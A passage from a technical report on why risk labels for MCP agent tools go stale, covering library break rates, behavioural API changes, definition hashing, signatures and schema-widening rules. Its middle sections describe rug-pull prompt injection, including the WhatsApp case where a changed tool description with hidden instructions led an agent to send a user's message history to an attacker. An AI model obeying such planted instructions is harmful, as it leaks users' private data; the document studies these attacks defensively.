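| 2.4.2 | Patch | Bug fixes, and existing uses keep working |
| 2.5.0 | Minor | New features, and existing uses keep working |
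| 3.0.0 | Major | Nothing about existing uses, which may fail |

A version that starts with zero, such as 0.8.2, marks early development and carries no promise at all.

Package managers, the programs that install libraries, use these numbers to choose which release to install. When a developer adds a library to a JavaScript project, npm by default records a range such as `^2.4.1`, which accepts every later release below 3.0.0. The next installation may therefore fetch newer code that nobody on the project has reviewed. If an MCP server uses such ranges and has no file that locks the exact versions, two users who install the same release of the server a week apart can get different versions of its dependencies.

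### How often minor and patch releases break existing uses

The longest record comes from Maven Central, the main public repository of Java packages. Raemaekers, van Deursen and Visser published the original study of it in 2017, using a snapshot from July 2011. They compared each release with the next and found breaking changes in 29.0% of 68,697 minor and patch upgrades. Minor upgrades broke existing uses about as often as major ones (35.7% against 35.9%), which suggested that maintainers paid little attention to the convention that only major releases should contain breaking changes.

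Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Bad?*, repeated the study with a more accurate comparison tool. They kept only libraries that at least one outside project used, and ignored parts of a library that its maintainers had marked as unstable. On the 2011 snapshot, the overall share of minor and patch upgrades that were breaking hardly changed, at 30.5%. But 72.7% of major upgrades now counted as breaking, compared with 24.2% of patches, so the version number did help users predict breakage.

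They then ran the same analysis on a larger snapshot that extends to 2018 and found a rate of 20.1%. The yearly rate fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. Maintainers are not to blame for part of the early rate, because the convention did not exist yet.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined 124,532 upgrades of Go libraries on GitHub. About half were in early development, so their maintainers had not promised compatibility. Among the minor and patch upgrades, 28.6% contained a breaking change. The monthly rate was falling here too, and by March 2023 it was 7.8%.

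| Study | Period | Minor and patch upgrades | Breaking | Minor only | Patch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central, original | 2005–2011 | 68,697 | 29.0% | 35.7% | 23.8% |
| Maven Central, repeated | 2005–2018 | 98,591 | 20.1% | 37.9% | 14.6% |
| Go | September 2018–March 2023 | 59,527 | 28.6% | 37.9% | 25.1% |

The more dependencies a program has, the more likely it is to receive a breaking change. Suppose an MCP server's dependencies receive ten minor or patch upgrades in a month, each with a 16% chance of containing a breaking change. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one upgrade contains a breaking change is 1 − 0.84<sup>10</sup>, or about 83%.

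Most of those breaks would not affect the server, because a program usually calls only a small part of each library. Ochoa and colleagues found that breaking changes affected 7.9% of 293,817 client projects (projects that use a library). Li and colleagues found that client programs in Go used only 3.1% of the changed elements, but a third of the clients used at least one, because a few of the changes were to widely used parts.

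All of these figures come from comparing a library's declarations, such as function names and argument types, across versions. Li and colleagues also counted changes to the values of named constants. If a maintainer changes a function's body but not its declaration, the comparison detects no change and the upgrade counts as compatible.

### Breaks that come from indirect dependencies

Running a project's tests can reveal changes that comparing declarations misses. In *I depended on you and you broke me*, Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023) tested 384 npm packages, sampled at random from about 410,000 that had tests and a public code repository. The registry data ran from December 2010 to April 2020. For each release in which a dependency had changed, they restored the dependency versions that npm would have installed at the time and ran the package's own tests.

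Of 3,230 releases, 1,276 failed. The researchers read the error logs and traced 450 of the failures (13.9% of the releases) to a change in a dependency. These 450 failures affected 45 of the 384 packages (11.7%). Grouped by cause, they formed 64 cases, of which minor and patch releases each caused about 44%.

In 37 of the 64 cases (57.8%), the change was in an indirect dependency. Most of these dependencies were two steps away from the package, like the error-reporting package that `share_file` uses through its storage library. Developers don't choose these packages and often don't know they are there. The exact share is uncertain because the sample is small and a single change accounts for six of the cases. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of Maven in which the share was much lower, at about a fifth.

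One of the npm cases took almost three years to appear. In November 2015, the package ember-cli-qunit changed the type of object that one of its functions returned, and nothing failed. In August 2018, another package, broccoli-plugin, started to check its inputs more strictly, and the two no longer worked together. An analyst looking at either update alone would have had little reason to object. The consequences of using a tool can change in the same way, so a label that depends on installed packages should record all their versions, not only the newest one.

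In 21.9% of the cases, nobody had documented the break in a changelog, issue report or pull request. Repairs took a median of seven days when the dependency's maintainers made them, and 134 days when the affected package's own maintainers had to. These faults made a program's tests fail, so developers had good reason to notice them. If a dependency's new behaviour makes a label false but no test fails, no error message prompts developers to investigate.

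A further 8.1% of the releases failed because something outside the package, such as data from an online service like Twitter, was no longer available. Choosing different library versions could not have prevented these failures.

### When only the behaviour changes

A *behavioural change* alters what code does while its names, types and arguments stay the same. Most of the breaking changes that maintainers knowingly make seem to be behavioural. In *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched the commit messages, changelogs and discussions of 381 randomly sampled popular JavaScript projects for changes that the developers had declared to be breaking. They classified 1,519 of these changes, from 131 projects, for which the developers had also given a reason, and found that 68.1% were behavioural.

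This figure is a share of declared breaking changes, not of releases, so it can't be combined with the Maven or Go rates. It also leaves out breaking changes that the developers never noticed. Still, it suggests that a study that compares only declarations will miss many breaking changes.

Two patterns were especially common. In 231 cases, developers changed how the code treats a particular option, for instance by no longer supporting one of its values. In 203 cases, more than an eighth of the total, they changed what happens when the caller leaves a value out. GitHub made this kind of change to `create_repository`.

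Python libraries have also changed defaults. Chen and colleagues reviewed 97 studies of breaking changes, one of which found 93 changed default arguments in three data-science libraries, 77 of them in Scikit-learn. In one example, identical code ran without an error under two successive releases, but the classifier it trained had an accuracy of 0.05 under the first and 0.82 under the second, because the maintainers had chosen a better default for a setting the code didn't mention.

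The review also includes a breakdown of 296 behavioural incompatibilities in Java libraries, from a study by Mostafa and colleagues:

| What changed | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The value that a function returns | 162 | 54.7% |
| The errors that it raises | 105 | 35.5% |
| The program's internal state, or a side effect | 29 | 9.8% |

A *side effect* is anything a function does besides returning a value, such as writing a file or sending a message. Consequence labels mostly describe side effects, so the last row is the closest thing in these studies to a count of consequence changes. It is still a poor estimate of *h*, because it includes changes to a program's memory that never reach the outside world and leaves out changed return values, which can lead to a harmful action later if a handler uses them to decide what to delete.

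### Why behavioural changes are hard to find

A program can find a removed function by comparing two lists of names, but finding a behavioural change requires running the code with an input that triggers the change and checking the right part of the result. Mostafa and colleagues found that maintainers had documented only 27.7% of the behavioural incompatibilities in their study, so reading the documentation would have missed most of them.

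A library's own tests catch many, but not all, of the breaking changes that its developers declare. Kong and colleagues ran the existing tests on 2,724 commits that developers had marked as breaking, and 19% of the commits passed. Some changes matter only under conditions that tests rarely create. For example, the maintainers of a library for GitHub's API removed an option that controlled redirects. The removal has an effect only when a server returns a redirect, which none of the tests covered.

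Client projects' tests are weaker still, because developers write them to check their own code. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers planted faults in the dependencies of 262 Java projects. The projects' tests caught 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones.

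In *differential testing*, the tester gives two versions of a program the same inputs and looks for differences between the results (*DiffTestGen*, 2026). The tester doesn't need to know the right answer. Any difference is a candidate for review, although it may be an intended improvement.

Monce and colleagues built Gilesi, a tool that applies this idea to a project's calls to a library. While the project's tests run, Gilesi records each call, its arguments, and the resulting value or error. After a library update, it records the same calls again and compares the two logs. The logs can differ even if no test fails, because the project may ignore the changed value or check only part of it.

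The experiment with Gilesi covered two Java libraries and 27 projects that use them. Each trial replaced the body of one library function with a single line that returned a default value. Gilesi detected 96% of the 158 replacements, and the projects' own tests detected 89%. Gilesi's advantage might be larger for the subtler changes that maintainers make, but the experiment didn't include any.

The seven replacements that Gilesi missed matter more for labels than the 151 it caught. In some of the seven, the original function wrote or sent something and returned no value. The replacement stopped that, but the log of returned values did not change. This kind of test, like most tests that compare only what a function returns to its caller, would also miss the opposite change, in which an update makes a function send data that it used to keep.

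Language models can write tests for code that has none, and these tests can detect some breaking library updates. *BreakGuard* (Raj, Baudry and Costa, 2026) evaluated this approach on 89 real updates of Java libraries, each known to break a project. A model wrote a test for every method in the project that called the library. The researchers kept the tests that passed with the old version and ran them again with the new one. The best set-up, which gave GPT-4o the whole surrounding class, detected 27 of the 89 breaks (30.3%).

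Much of the shortfall came from tests that didn't compile. GPT-4o produced usable tests for only 31 of the 89 updates, and those tests caught the break in 27 of those 31. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably produce usable tests for far more of the updates.

Across all the set-ups, 95.1% of the 3,566 tests that detected a break did so because the program crashed on a missing class or function. Only 25 of them (0.7%) compared a value with the expected one. For consequence labels, a more capable model would help only if someone asked it to check the effects of a call.

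Once a test has failed, differential testing can also help find the cause. In *Who Broke Me?* (2026), Chen, Bi and colleagues collected 100 behavioural breaks in Python and JavaScript projects. One came from a chat program that used the library lodash to pick three random items from a list. After a lodash upgrade, the same call returned only one. JavaScript ignores extra arguments, so the call still ran, and the error messages pointed to the test file rather than to lodash.

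Their tool runs the failing test with both versions of the library, finds the first relevant call whose result differs, and selects the parts of the library's changes that mention it. This evidence raised the rate at which AI agents repaired the projects by up to 17%. Selection was necessary because the full list of changes between two versions had a median length of 115,866 lines. An analyst checking a label after an update faces the same amount of text, without a failing test to narrow it down.

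An analyst who reads a library's new source code may still be wrong about how the running program behaves. Chen and colleagues describe how this can happen in Java, whose compiler copies the values of certain constants into the programs that use them. Suppose a storage library has a constant for the number of days a deleted file stays recoverable, and its maintainer raises it from 7 to 30. A server that nobody has recompiled still uses 7, so a label that gives the recovery period as 30 days would be false for that server, although it matches the library's source.

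Differential tests can compare effects. Kim and Kang did this with GitHub's server by comparing its outgoing requests instead of its replies to the client. A general version would run both releases in an isolated environment and record the files they write, the addresses they contact and the data they send. It would still find only the effects that the chosen inputs trigger.

### Changes in web APIs

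A *web API* is a service that programs call over a network, such as the storage provider behind `share_file`. Its operator can replace the running code for every user at once. Developers can't keep an old copy, as they can with a library, so they can keep the old behaviour only if the operator still offers the older version.

Web API operators often publish a specification, commonly in the OpenAPI format, that lists the API's addresses (paths) and the fields that each request accepts and each response contains. Researchers can compare successive specifications much as they compare library declarations. Chen and colleagues report results from Serbout and Pautasso's study of 3,075 web APIs.

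| Breaking change | APIs with at least one | Share of the 3,075 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a path without first marking it as deprecated | 1,211 | 39% |
| Changed the type of a field in a response | 714 | 23% |
| Removed a required field from a response | 409 | 13% |
| Removed a permitted value from a response | 319 | 10% |

*Deprecating* a path means warning users that it will be removed. In almost two fifths of the APIs, then, the operator had at some point removed a path without first deprecating it. The figures count APIs over their recorded histories, which differ in length, so they aren't yearly rates.

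They also cover only what a specification contains. The review describes a case in Microsoft's Azure networking APIs, where a new field called `ipTags` appeared in responses before it appeared in the documentation. Programs that couldn't handle an unknown field failed. A comparison of specifications at the time would have missed the change. Other studies in the review found that operators changed how users log in and how many requests they may send.

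A change to permissions can matter more for a label. In DHIS2, a health information system, an account needed permission to add "predictors" before it could run one, up to version 2.26. From version 2.27, it needed a separate permission to run them. An agent's account that had the run permission but not the add permission would have been unable to run predictors before the update and able to run them afterwards. If an analyst had labelled the tool by what that account could do before the update, the label would now be too mild.

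None of these studies measures how often web APIs change their behaviour while the specification stays the same. To measure this, an outsider would have to send the same requests repeatedly over months and compare the effects, many of which are hidden inside the operator's systems.

### Three kinds of compatibility

Google's design rules for web APIs treat compatibility as more than a matter of declarations. The rule on the subject, known as AIP-180, distinguishes three kinds:

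- *Source compatibility* means that code written for the old version still compiles and runs with the new version of the client library, the package that developers use to call the API.
- *Wire compatibility* means that a program built for the old version can still exchange messages with the new server.
- *Semantic compatibility* means that such a program still gets the results that a reasonable developer would expect.

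If the storage provider renames a function in its client library but leaves the messages alone, it breaks source compatibility, and programs that already run are unaffected. If it renames a field in the messages from `recipient` to `shared_with`, it breaks wire compatibility, because the server can no longer process old requests. If its delete operation used to move files to a recycle bin and now erases them at once, it breaks only semantic compatibility, because every request and response looks the same as before.

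Semantic compatibility is the closest of the three to what a consequence label needs, but the two differ. When GitHub made new repositories private by default, developers who relied on the old default got an unexpected result, but no label became too mild. Conversely, when an operator adds an option, such as the `public` audience for `share_file`, the label becomes false even though the change is compatible in all three senses, since every old program still works as its developer expects.

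### Breaking changes and consequence changes

A change that breaks programs therefore doesn't necessarily make a label false, and vice versa. The table shows both effects for a `delete_file` tool, which is labelled "reversible write" because users can restore files from the provider's recycle bin.

| Change by the provider | Do existing programs fail? | Is the label still true? |
|---|---|---|
| Renames the field `path` to `file_path` | Yes | Yes |
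| Erases files at once instead of moving them to the bin | No | No |
| Removes the operation that restores files | Only those that restore files | No |
| Makes deletion faster | No | Yes |

The renamed field stops the tool working until somebody updates the handler, but it can't make a deletion worse. The loss of the recycle bin is the dangerous change, because the agent and the handler keep working as before and every test that checks for a successful response still passes.

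The removed restore operation shows that a label can depend on more than the operation it describes. Deletion works as before, but the user can no longer undo it. If one of the removed paths that Serbout and Pautasso counted was the way to reverse another operation, its removal would have made a "reversible" label false for a tool that never called that path. An analyst who labels a tool as reversible should therefore record which operation reverses it and watch that operation for changes too.

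The reasons maintainers give for breaking changes also suggest that the overlap is small. In the one Java study that Chen and colleagues found with detailed figures, maintainers made 32% of 59 breaking changes to add features and 53% to simplify a library or make it easier to maintain. Simplifying mostly involves removing and renaming things, which seldom gives a tool new capabilities. Those tend to come with new features, which semantic versioning allows in a minor release as long as old uses keep working, so labels could become inaccurate even if every maintainer followed the convention.

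Break rates are therefore only a proxy for the rate at which labels become stale, and they can mislead in both directions. Let *b* be the share of upgrades that contain a breaking change, *s<sub>b</sub>* the share of those that make a given label false, and *s<sub>n</sub>* the same share among the upgrades that break nothing. The share of all upgrades that make the label false is

*b × s<sub>b</sub> + (1 − b) × s<sub>n</sub>*.

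The Maven and Go studies estimate *b* for changes in declarations, but nobody has measured the other two rates. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 20%, that 2% of breaking upgrades make a label false, and that 1% of other upgrades do. About 1.2% of all upgrades would then produce a stale label. A company that checked its labels only after breaking upgrades would miss two thirds of the stale ones, even though a breaking upgrade is twice as likely to cause one.

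## Hashing tool definitions to detect changes after approval

A company that can detect each change to its own tools doesn't need to know how often tools change in general. The easiest way to detect changes is to compare tool definitions over time. In April 2025, security researchers showed why a client needs to do this.

Invariant Labs, an agent security company, describes the demonstration in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). Its researchers connected an agent to two MCP servers. One was an ordinary WhatsApp server, which could read and send the user's messages. The researchers controlled the other, which offered a tool that returned a random fact.

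The fact tool had a harmless description when the user installed the server and approved the tool. The second time the server started, it published a different description with hidden instructions about sending WhatsApp messages. The model read these instructions along with its other tool definitions and sent the user's message history to a phone number the researchers had chosen. Some clients had shown the original description but did not notify users that it had changed.

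The attack worked without the agent calling the fact tool, so isolating that server's code would not have stopped it. The client asked the user to confirm the WhatsApp message, but the dialog showed only a phone number and a short greeting, with the rest of the message out of view.

Both tools' consequence labels could have been accurate throughout. The fact tool's code did not need to do anything harmful, and a correct label for the WhatsApp tool would already have been "sends data outside". The fact tool's new description changed how the model used the WhatsApp tool, which the user had good reason to trust. Comparing definitions can therefore reveal some attacks that accurate labels don't prevent, as well as some changes that make labels stale.

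Six days earlier, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) had warned of such rug pulls and recommended checking a hash of a tool's description before executing the tool. That check would have come too late in the WhatsApp attack, so the client has to compare the definitions before it passes them to the model.

### How to compute and compare the hashes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. Even a one-character change to the text gives a different value, so a client can detect changes by comparing hashes:

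1. Request the tool list and collect all its pages.
2. From each tool definition, keep the fields that the check should cover.
3. Put these fields into a canonical form, which is always the same text for the same data.
4. Hash the text for each tool.
5. Sort the tools by name, then hash the list of names and hashes to get one value for the whole server.
6. When a person approves the tools, store the hashes with the full definitions, the server's address and the consequence labels.
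7. At each later listing, repeat steps 1 to 5 and compare the server's hash with the stored one. If they differ, compare the tools one by one.
8. Keep any new or changed tool from the model until a person approves it or an automatic rule accepts it.

If *d<sub>i</sub>* is the chosen part of tool *i*'s definition, *n<sub>i</sub>* its name and *C* the canonical form, the hashes for a server with *k* tools are

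*h<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(C(d<sub>i</sub>))* and *H = SHA-256(C([[n<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>], …, [n<sub>k</sub>, h<sub>k</sub>]]))*.

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The client can confirm that nothing has changed by comparing a single value, the server's hash *H*. If *H* has changed, the client can compare the tool hashes *h<sub>i</sub>* to find which tools changed.

The client has to collect every page because a server can split a long tool list. According to MCP Ruby SDK's *Pagination*, the client has to keep requesting pages until the server omits the `nextCursor` marker. If a server lists 60 tools in pages of 50 and the client reads only the first page, the check will miss any change to the last ten. The client also has to sort the tools because Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that servers return them in a consistent order.

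The canonical form is needed because the same data can be written as many different JSON texts, for example with more spaces or with the keys in another order. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (RFC 8785), defines a single form. pkg.go.dev's *JSON Canonicalization* documents a program that implements the scheme. The program sorts the keys of every object, including nested ones, and writes numbers and text in one fixed way, so that 10.0 becomes 10, for example.

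The scheme keeps arrays in their original order because order can carry meaning. But in an input schema, the order of the required arguments or permitted values makes no difference. If the maintainer of `share_file` moves "team" ahead of "colleague", the hash changes even though the tool accepts the same calls. A client can avoid this false alarm by sorting those arrays before hashing.

A client that compares only its own hashes can use any consistent method. FastMCP's *Tool Fingerprinting*, a guide from a Python framework for building MCP servers, sorts the keys with Python's standard JSON functions. Python keeps 10.0 where RFC 8785 requires 10, so the two methods can produce different hashes for the same definition. A publisher and its users need to agree on one method if they want to compare hashes with each other.

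The client stores the full definitions because a person approving a change needs to see it, and nobody can recover a text from its hash. MCPProxy's help page *MCPX QUARANTINE TOOL CHANGED* describes such a review. MCPProxy, a program that sits between clients and servers, holds back the changed tool and displays the old and new definitions side by side. The user can approve that tool, approve all the server's changes, or disable the server.

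The client also needs to store the hashes somewhere an MCP server can't write. A server on the user's own machine often runs with the user's permissions, so a malicious one could otherwise overwrite the hashes.

A client that works from a cached tool list won't detect a change until it fetches the list again. A gateway between the client and the server may add further delay, because the Model Context Protocol lets shared intermediaries cache any tool list that the server marks as "public".

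### A change of key order and a change of hint

Suppose the file server also has a `list_shares` tool, which the company has labelled "read-only". At approval, the server sends this definition:

```json
{"name": "list_shares",
 "description": "List the files you have shared.",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object"},
 "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": true}}
```

The client removes the spaces between elements, sorts the keys and hashes the result:

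```json
{"annotations":{"readOnlyHint":true},"description":"List the files you have shared.","inputSchema":{"type":"object"},"name":"list_shares"}
```

On Monday, the operator upgrades the server's web framework, and the new version writes `description` before `name`. On Tuesday, the maintainer changes the tool so that listing shares also withdraws expired ones, and changes `readOnlyHint` to false. In the table, R1 to R3 are hashes of the text as it arrived, and C1 and C2 are hashes of the canonical form.

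| Listing | Difference from the previous listing | Hash of the raw text | Hash of the canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | | R1 | C1 |
| Monday | Keys in another order | R2 | C1 |
| Tuesday | `readOnlyHint` is false | R3 | C2 |

A client that hashes the raw text raises an alarm on both days, while one that hashes the canonical form raises an alarm only for Tuesday's change, which made the "read-only" label stale.

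The client can detect the change only because the maintainer updated the hint. The client also needs to hash the hints, because the name, description and input schema haven't changed.

Two definitions with the same meaning can still have different hashes, even in canonical form. If the maintainer had left out `readOnlyHint` instead of setting it to false, the meaning would be the same, because false is the default, but the hash would be different. A client could avoid this by filling in the protocol's default values before hashing.

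### Added, removed and renamed tools

Vercel, a web development company, added two functions for this kind of check to version 7.0.19 of its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. One computes a hash for each tool. The other compares two sets of hashes and sorts the differences into added, removed and changed tools, according to the source code shown on Socket's package analysis site. The application's developer has to store the approved hashes and decide how to respond to differences.

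A newly added tool has no approved hash or label, so it needs its own analysis. A client that compares hashes only for previously approved tools would pass the new tool to the model unchecked, and the tool's description could contain hidden instructions like those in the WhatsApp attack.

Removing a tool may affect another tool's label, for example if the removed tool could undo `share_file`. The client should keep the removed tool's record so that, if the tool returns, the client can compare it with the approved version.

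A renamed tool appears in Vercel's comparison as one removed tool and one added tool. The client could match them by hashing the definitions without their names, which would help a reviewer recognise the rename. It shouldn't transfer the old label automatically, because the server may run different code under the new name. FastMCP's method identifies a tool by its name and version together, so when a maintainer changes the version from 1.0 to 1.1, the tool also appears as one removed and one added, even though its name is the same.

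Different servers can offer tools with the same name, so the client should store each record under the server's address. The client can then also detect when a server moves to another host, even if every hash still matches.

### What to include in the hash

FastMCP lets each application choose which fields to hash, because applications use tool definitions for different purposes. Its basic method hashes the tool's name, version and input schema. FastMCP's guide suggests adding the description if, for example, a model uses it to choose tools, and the risk hints if they influence decisions. Both conditions usually apply to an agent that relies on consequence labels. Vercel's function hashes the title, description and input schema, but not the risk hints.

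Invariant Labs chose a much narrower check for mcp-scan, a program that examines the MCP servers installed on a user's machine. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced the program four days after the WhatsApp demonstration and presented "tool pinning", a comparison of hashes, as its defence against rug pulls. The program hashed only each tool's description. The table compares what the methods detect:

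| Change to a tool | mcp-scan | FastMCP's basic method | Vercel | Hash of the whole definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in the description | Detected | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| New permitted value, such as `public` | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| `readOnlyHint` changes to false | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Corrected spelling in the description | False alarm | No alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
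| New handler behind the same definition | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Ameur and colleagues tested mcp-scan with a file-reading tool whose input schema changed while its name and description stayed the same. The new schema removed a restriction on which files the tool could read and added an argument for a web address to send data to. The scanner gave no warning. It would also have missed hidden instructions in an argument's description, which is part of the input schema. Shen and colleagues point out that the model reads these nested descriptions too.

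The scanner also used MD5, an old hash function for which researchers can construct two different inputs with the same hash. This matters for rug pulls because the attacker writes both the harmless and the harmful description, and could try to make their hashes match. That would be harder if both had to be readable, but a client can avoid the problem by using SHA-256, as FastMCP and Vercel do.

A scanner also detects changes only when someone runs it. If a user scans on Monday and the server changes a tool's description on Tuesday, the agent may read the new description before the next scan.

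mcp-scan no longer makes the comparison at all. The security company Snyk now publishes the program as Agent Scan, and Ameur and colleagues report that version 0.4.6 removed the pinning. Snyk's page for that release gives no reason, and neither does the current documentation on Snyk's project page. The page for version 0.4.5, the last with the feature, already left it out of the program's description. Snyk's instructions tell users to run the latest version each time, so people who followed them would have lost the check at the next scan after the update.

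Hashing the whole definition detects the most changes but also causes the most false alarms. In the sample of releases that Ameur and colleagues studied, it would have required 2,004 re-approvals, 807 of them only because a description or title had changed. Some definitions may change at almost every listing, for example if a server puts its build time in the metadata field.

Leaving the description out of the hash would remove many of these alarms, but it would also let the WhatsApp attack through. A client could instead keep two hashes for each tool, one for text meant for the model and one for everything else. A change in the text would first go to an automatic check for hidden instructions and for statements about the tool's behaviour. A change in the permitted arguments or the hints would trigger re-analysis of the label. The text check has to cover behaviour because the description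 may be the only part of a definition that mentions a new default, as with GitHub's `private` argument.

### Trust on first use

A client can use a stored hash to detect that a definition has changed, but not to determine whether the original was safe. Most clients have no independent copy to compare the original with, so they accept the first version they see and check later versions against it, an approach called *trust on first use*. Remote login programs do the same when they save a server's key after the first connection.

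Trail of Bits, a security company, uses the approach in mcp-context-protector, a program that runs between a client and a server. According to Glama's directory page for the program, *mcp-context-protector*, it records the server's configuration on first use and treats later changes as possible rug pulls. If anything differs, the program blocks the server's tools until the user approves the new configuration.

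Trust on first use works against the WhatsApp attack because the first description was harmless. If it had contained the hidden instructions, the client would have stored its hash and raised an alarm when someone removed them. The first version therefore needs a proper review. The client should also compute the hash from the exact definition the analyst labelled, because the server may publish a new version between the analysis and the approval.

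New laptops and agents that run in a fresh container for every task have no stored hashes, so they treat the connection as a first use and accept whatever definitions the server offers at the time. Colleagues who install the same server a month apart may approve different definitions. A company can avoid both problems by reviewing the tools once and distributing the approved hashes to all its clients.

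Shared hashes would also help against an attacker who sends different definitions to different people. Invariant Labs notes that the attack it describes could target a particular group of users. A reviewer outside that group would see only the harmless description, but the targeted users' clients would detect that their definition didn't match the one the company approved.

During a gradual update, old and new copies of a server may both respond to requests, so the hash switches back and forth. If the company has approved both definitions, the client can accept either hash. Once the last old copy has stopped, the company should withdraw its approval of the old definition so that a later rollback raises an alarm.

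### What ETDI's signatures add

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that would put a digital signature on every tool definition. The publisher signs each definition with a private key, and clients use the matching public key to check that the publisher signed exactly that text. The signed definition contains the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions. The publisher can't change a version after signing it and has to issue a new one.

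A client rejects any definition whose signature is invalid. If the signature is valid, the next step depends on what the user has already approved:

- If the tool is new to the client, the user has to approve it.
- If the version number is higher than the approved one, the user has to approve the new version, however small the change.
- If the version number is the same, the client compares the hash of the definition with the stored one. If they differ, it records possible tampering and asks the user again.
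- If the version number is lower, the client logs a warning and follows a local policy, which may allow or block the older version.

The rule for lower version numbers matters for rollbacks. Bhatt and colleagues' simplified code accepts an older version that the policy allows as the new approved version, without asking the user. A company that uses consequence labels would need a stricter policy that also restores the older release's label.

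A client can use a stored hash to detect that a definition has changed, but it needs a signature to check who vouched for the definition. If an attacker takes over a gateway and rewrites the definitions that pass through it, a client with only stored hashes asks the user whether to accept the change, and the user may say yes. A client that checks signatures rejects the altered definitions without asking, because the attacker can't sign them without the publisher's private key.

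Signatures also help at first use, when there is no stored hash. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, an attacker copies a document scanner's name, description, schema and company name. The copy looks identical to the original, but it fails the signature check if the client already has the real company's public key. Clients therefore need a reliable source of keys, such as a trusted registry or a list that comes with the application.

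A valid signature doesn't make a change safe. In the WhatsApp attack, Invariant Labs controlled the fact tool's server and could have signed both descriptions with its own key. ETDI would have asked the user to approve the second version, so the outcome would have depended on whether the user read the new description and understood its purpose. An attacker who steals an honest publisher's private key can also sign harmful versions. In a variant of ETDI, an identity provider issues a signed token for each version of a tool. The provider can revoke the token after such a theft, which stops further use of the tool but doesn't undo earlier calls.

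Requiring approval for every new version creates extra requests when a publisher raises the version number without changing anything else in the definition. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that designers need to balance security against usability here. But the extra requests can help keep labels accurate if publishers raise the version number whenever the handler changes, because clients can then detect code changes that an ordinary definition hash would miss.

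Adoption is another obstacle. Shen and colleagues note that MCP has no mandatory cryptographic check of a server's identity or content, and name signed definitions as one remedy. Until many publishers sign their tools, a client that blocks unsigned definitions will have few tools to offer, and one that only warns about them will show warnings constantly.

### Changes that leave the definition as it was

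Bhatt and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with a tool that changes the user's desktop wallpaper. Weeks after the user approves it, the publisher changes the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads any matches. The tool keeps its name and version number, 1.0.

If a tool's behavior changes but its definition doesn't, the definition hash can't detect the change and the signature remains valid. ETDI requires a new version when the tool's functionality changes, but a publisher can deliberately ignore the rule or may not notice that an updated dependency has changed what the tool does.

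ETDI also lets a publisher include a hash of the specification for the API that a tool uses. If the storage provider behind `share_file` adds an operation to its specification, for example, the hash changes and the publisher has to sign a new version. But the wallpaper tool could upload files without any change to a specification. The publisher also supplies the hash, so it could keep the old one after a specification changes, and the client would detect this only by obtaining the specification and checking the hash independently.

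The permissions in a signed definition offer better protection if something enforces them. The wallpaper tool's definition listed only permissions to use the internet and change the wallpaper. If the operating system gave the tool no access to the documents folder, the new code would fail to read the files, even though every hash and signature check passed. The user's machine can't impose such limits on a hosted tool, because its code runs elsewhere.

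Ameur and colleagues tried this kind of change on an artificial server, changing the tool's behaviour but keeping its schema identical. A check that compared definitions let the harmful call through, as did every other rule they tested.

Attack text can also reach the model outside tool definitions. In a second version of the WhatsApp demonstration, Invariant Labs removed the malicious server and put the instructions in an incoming WhatsApp message. The agent read the message through the trusted server and leaked the user's contacts. Comparing hashes would not have detected this attack, because no definition had changed.

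## SchemaCaps: deciding which schema changes need a new approval

A definition hash lets a client detect that a tool has changed, but somebody still has to decide whether the change matters. In November 2026, Ameur and colleagues proposed SchemaCaps, a rule that automates part of this decision. It compares a tool's old and new input schemas to check whether the update lets an agent do more than the user approved. If so, the client asks the user for approval again. Otherwise, it carries the old approval over to the new schema, a step the researchers call *re-binding*.

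The SchemaCaps paper's opening example is Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an agent run commands and work with files on the user's machine. Release 0.1.35 added an optional `shell` argument to its `execute_command` tool, which selects the program that interprets the command, such as bash or PowerShell. According to the release notes (*github wonderwhy-er/DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*), an agent can omit the argument to get the default shell, or set it to something like `/bin/zsh`.

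Every call that worked before the update still works, so a developer looking for breaking changes would find none. But a new argument lets the agent choose which program interprets its commands.

### Compatibility and widening

Write *Calls(S)* for all the sets of arguments that a schema *S* accepts. An update from *S* to *S′* is *compatible* if every old call is still valid:

*Calls(S) ⊆ Calls(S′)*.

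The update widens nothing if every call that the new schema accepts was already valid before:

*Calls(S′) ⊆ Calls(S)*.

The two conditions run in opposite directions. The table applies them to the permitted audiences of `share_file`, which were originally "colleague" and "team".

| Change to the list | Do all old calls still work? | Does the schema accept new calls? | A compatibility rule | A rule against widening |
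|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts "team" first | Yes | No | Accepts | Accepts |
| Adds "public" | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Requires approval |
| Removes "team" | No | No | Requires approval | Accepts |
| Replaces "team" with "public" | No | Yes | Requires approval | Requires approval |

Compatibility is the right test for a developer who wants existing programs to keep running. Habib, Shinnar and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Type Safety with JSON Subschema* from the Washington Post, whose content system added "stock" and "handout" to a list of four permitted categories. They consider this change fine for programs that send the category in a request, but note that it could break programs that receive it in a response. But a longer list in a request also gives an agent more choices, which matters to someone who approved the tool.

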